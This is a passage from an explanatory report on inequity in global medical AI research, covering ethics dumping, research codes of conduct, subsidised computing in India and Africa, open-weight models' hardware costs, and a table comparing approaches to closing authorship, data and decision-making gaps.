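Ethics dumping means taking research that would be unacceptable in the researchers' own country to a poorer one, often because ethical review is weaker there. A much-criticised case is the cervical cancer trials that began in India in the late 1990s, some with American funding. The researchers compared screened and unscreened women, although screening was routine in the United States. Defenders argued that most Indian women had no access to screening, so the unscreened group received the usual care. Critics said that the usual care was poor and that the researchers knew screening saved lives.

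Similar cases could arise with medical AI. A company might test an unproven diagnostic tool in a country with no rules for medical software, or collect scans where patients have little power to refuse. The local ethics committee may have nobody who can judge the software. But a trial isn't ethics dumping merely because it takes place in a poor country. The Nairobi trial, for example, had Kenyan leadership and tested a tool that local clinics already used. Avoiding such trials would leave patients with tools that nobody has tested on people like them.

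Several sets of rules address these problems.

- The Global Code of Conduct for Research in Resource-Poor Settings (2018) says that local partners should help decide whether a study is relevant, and should take part in its design, data ownership and authorship. It also asks for approval from an ethics committee in the host country even if one elsewhere has already agreed. The European Commission applies the code to research it funds.
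- The Cape Town Statement (2022) asks funders, journals and universities, as well as researchers, to make partnerships fairer.
- The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors reserves authorship for people who contribute substantially to the research, help to write or revise the paper, approve the final version and answer for the work. It adds that anyone who meets the first condition should get the chance to meet the others.

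Without that last point, a lead author could exclude the doctors who gathered the data by never sending them a draft. The rules are weakest on enforcement. A funder can withhold money and a journal can reject a paper, but a company that funds its own work and publishes nothing can ignore both.

### Computing power and open-weight models

Because a typical AI paper needs only about four GPUs, a modest shared facility could support many researchers.

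India has gone furthest in this direction among the lower-income countries. Its national AI programme, approved in 2024, aimed for at least 10,000 GPUs, and by late 2025 the government said more than 38,000 were available at subsidised prices of under a dollar an hour. At four per project, that is enough for about 9,500 projects at once. Even if every chip is as fast as an H100, the total is less than 1% of Google's computing power. The programme can therefore help India publish more, but it won't close the gap in the largest models. The number of chips also doesn't show how many medical researchers use, so usage figures would be more informative.

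Most African plans are still pledges. In April 2025 a summit in Kigali announced a $60 billion fund for AI in Africa. *Africa Is Missing Out on the Global AI Investment Boom, AfDB Warns* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that 19 months later the African Development Bank still saw only limited benefits for the continent from global investment in AI and computing. GSMA's priority targets for 2030 include ten regional computing centres and subsidised GPUs for 5,000 developers a year. The University of Cape Town is to lead a shared computing initiative for African universities, announced in March 2026.

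Training programmes can start sooner because they need less equipment. *Google-Backed AI Research Programme Reaches South African Universities* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a course in advanced AI for lecturers from five universities. Each lecturer who stays may teach hundreds of students.

The United Nations has so far provided advice but no computing power. The General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in 2025, and Marivate is one of its members. The Secretary-General has also called for a $3 billion fund to help countries develop AI skills, data and computing, but it is still only a proposal.

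#### Open-weight models

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so a hospital can use one without sending records abroad. It can also train the model further on local notes, which worked well for small medical models in Pakistan. If the developer changes or withdraws the model, the hospital can keep its copy. The clinics in Nairobi lack this protection because their assistant depends on OpenAI continuing to offer GPT-4o.

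But a free model can still be expensive to run. At the usual precision, each parameter takes two bytes of memory:

8 billion parameters × 2 bytes = 16 gigabytes

405 billion parameters × 2 bytes = 810 gigabytes

A small model fits on one good graphics card, while Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters needs at least 11 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Compression can reduce that number but makes the model somewhat less accurate. In 2024, this version of Llama 3 was among the three best models on AfriMed-QA, while the models that a small clinic could have run itself were among the worst. Small models have improved a lot since then, so the gap is probably smaller now.

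### Which gaps the approaches close

| Approach | Authorship | Data | Priorities | Decision rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indaba and Masakhane | Some new papers, but no good evidence on careers | Yes, for languages | Members choose their own topics | African leadership, mostly foreign money |
| Lacuna Fund | Not measured | Yes, more than 75 datasets | Partly, through its calls for proposals | Moving to African and Latin American partners |
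| AfriMed-QA | Yes, though perhaps not in lead-author counts | Yes, for testing | Partly | Shared with a company and American institutions |
| Federated learning | Depends on the agreement | Only for hospitals with digital records | Usually not | Hospitals keep their records but rarely choose the task |
| Joint projects | Yes, but less often as first author | Often, though the data may go abroad | Depends on who applies for the money | Often with the richer partner |
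| Shared computing | Indirectly | No | Only if local researchers decide who gets access | With whoever owns the machines |
| Open-weight models | Indirectly | No | Hospitals can adapt them to local needs | Over the copy, but not over how the developer trained it |

Efforts to bring in more countries have done least to change who makes decisions about AI. *An Introspective Look at the African AI Landscape* (Nigatu, 2026) reports on a workshop at the 2026 Indaba where participants discussed what African control of AI would require. Nigatu argues that current efforts concentrate on data, although control also depends on computing, funding, policy and whether local communities share in the profits. For example, a hospital could own all its records and still have to accept whatever model a foreign company offers.

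The approaches also depend on one another. A new dataset is of limited use without researchers who can train a model on it, and those researchers may emigrate if they have no computers or salaries at home. A country that can afford only one programme might therefore do best to start with what its researchers lack most. In India that may be data and trials, since researchers there already publish many papers. In much of sub-Saharan Africa it may be paid research posts, which few of these programmes provide.
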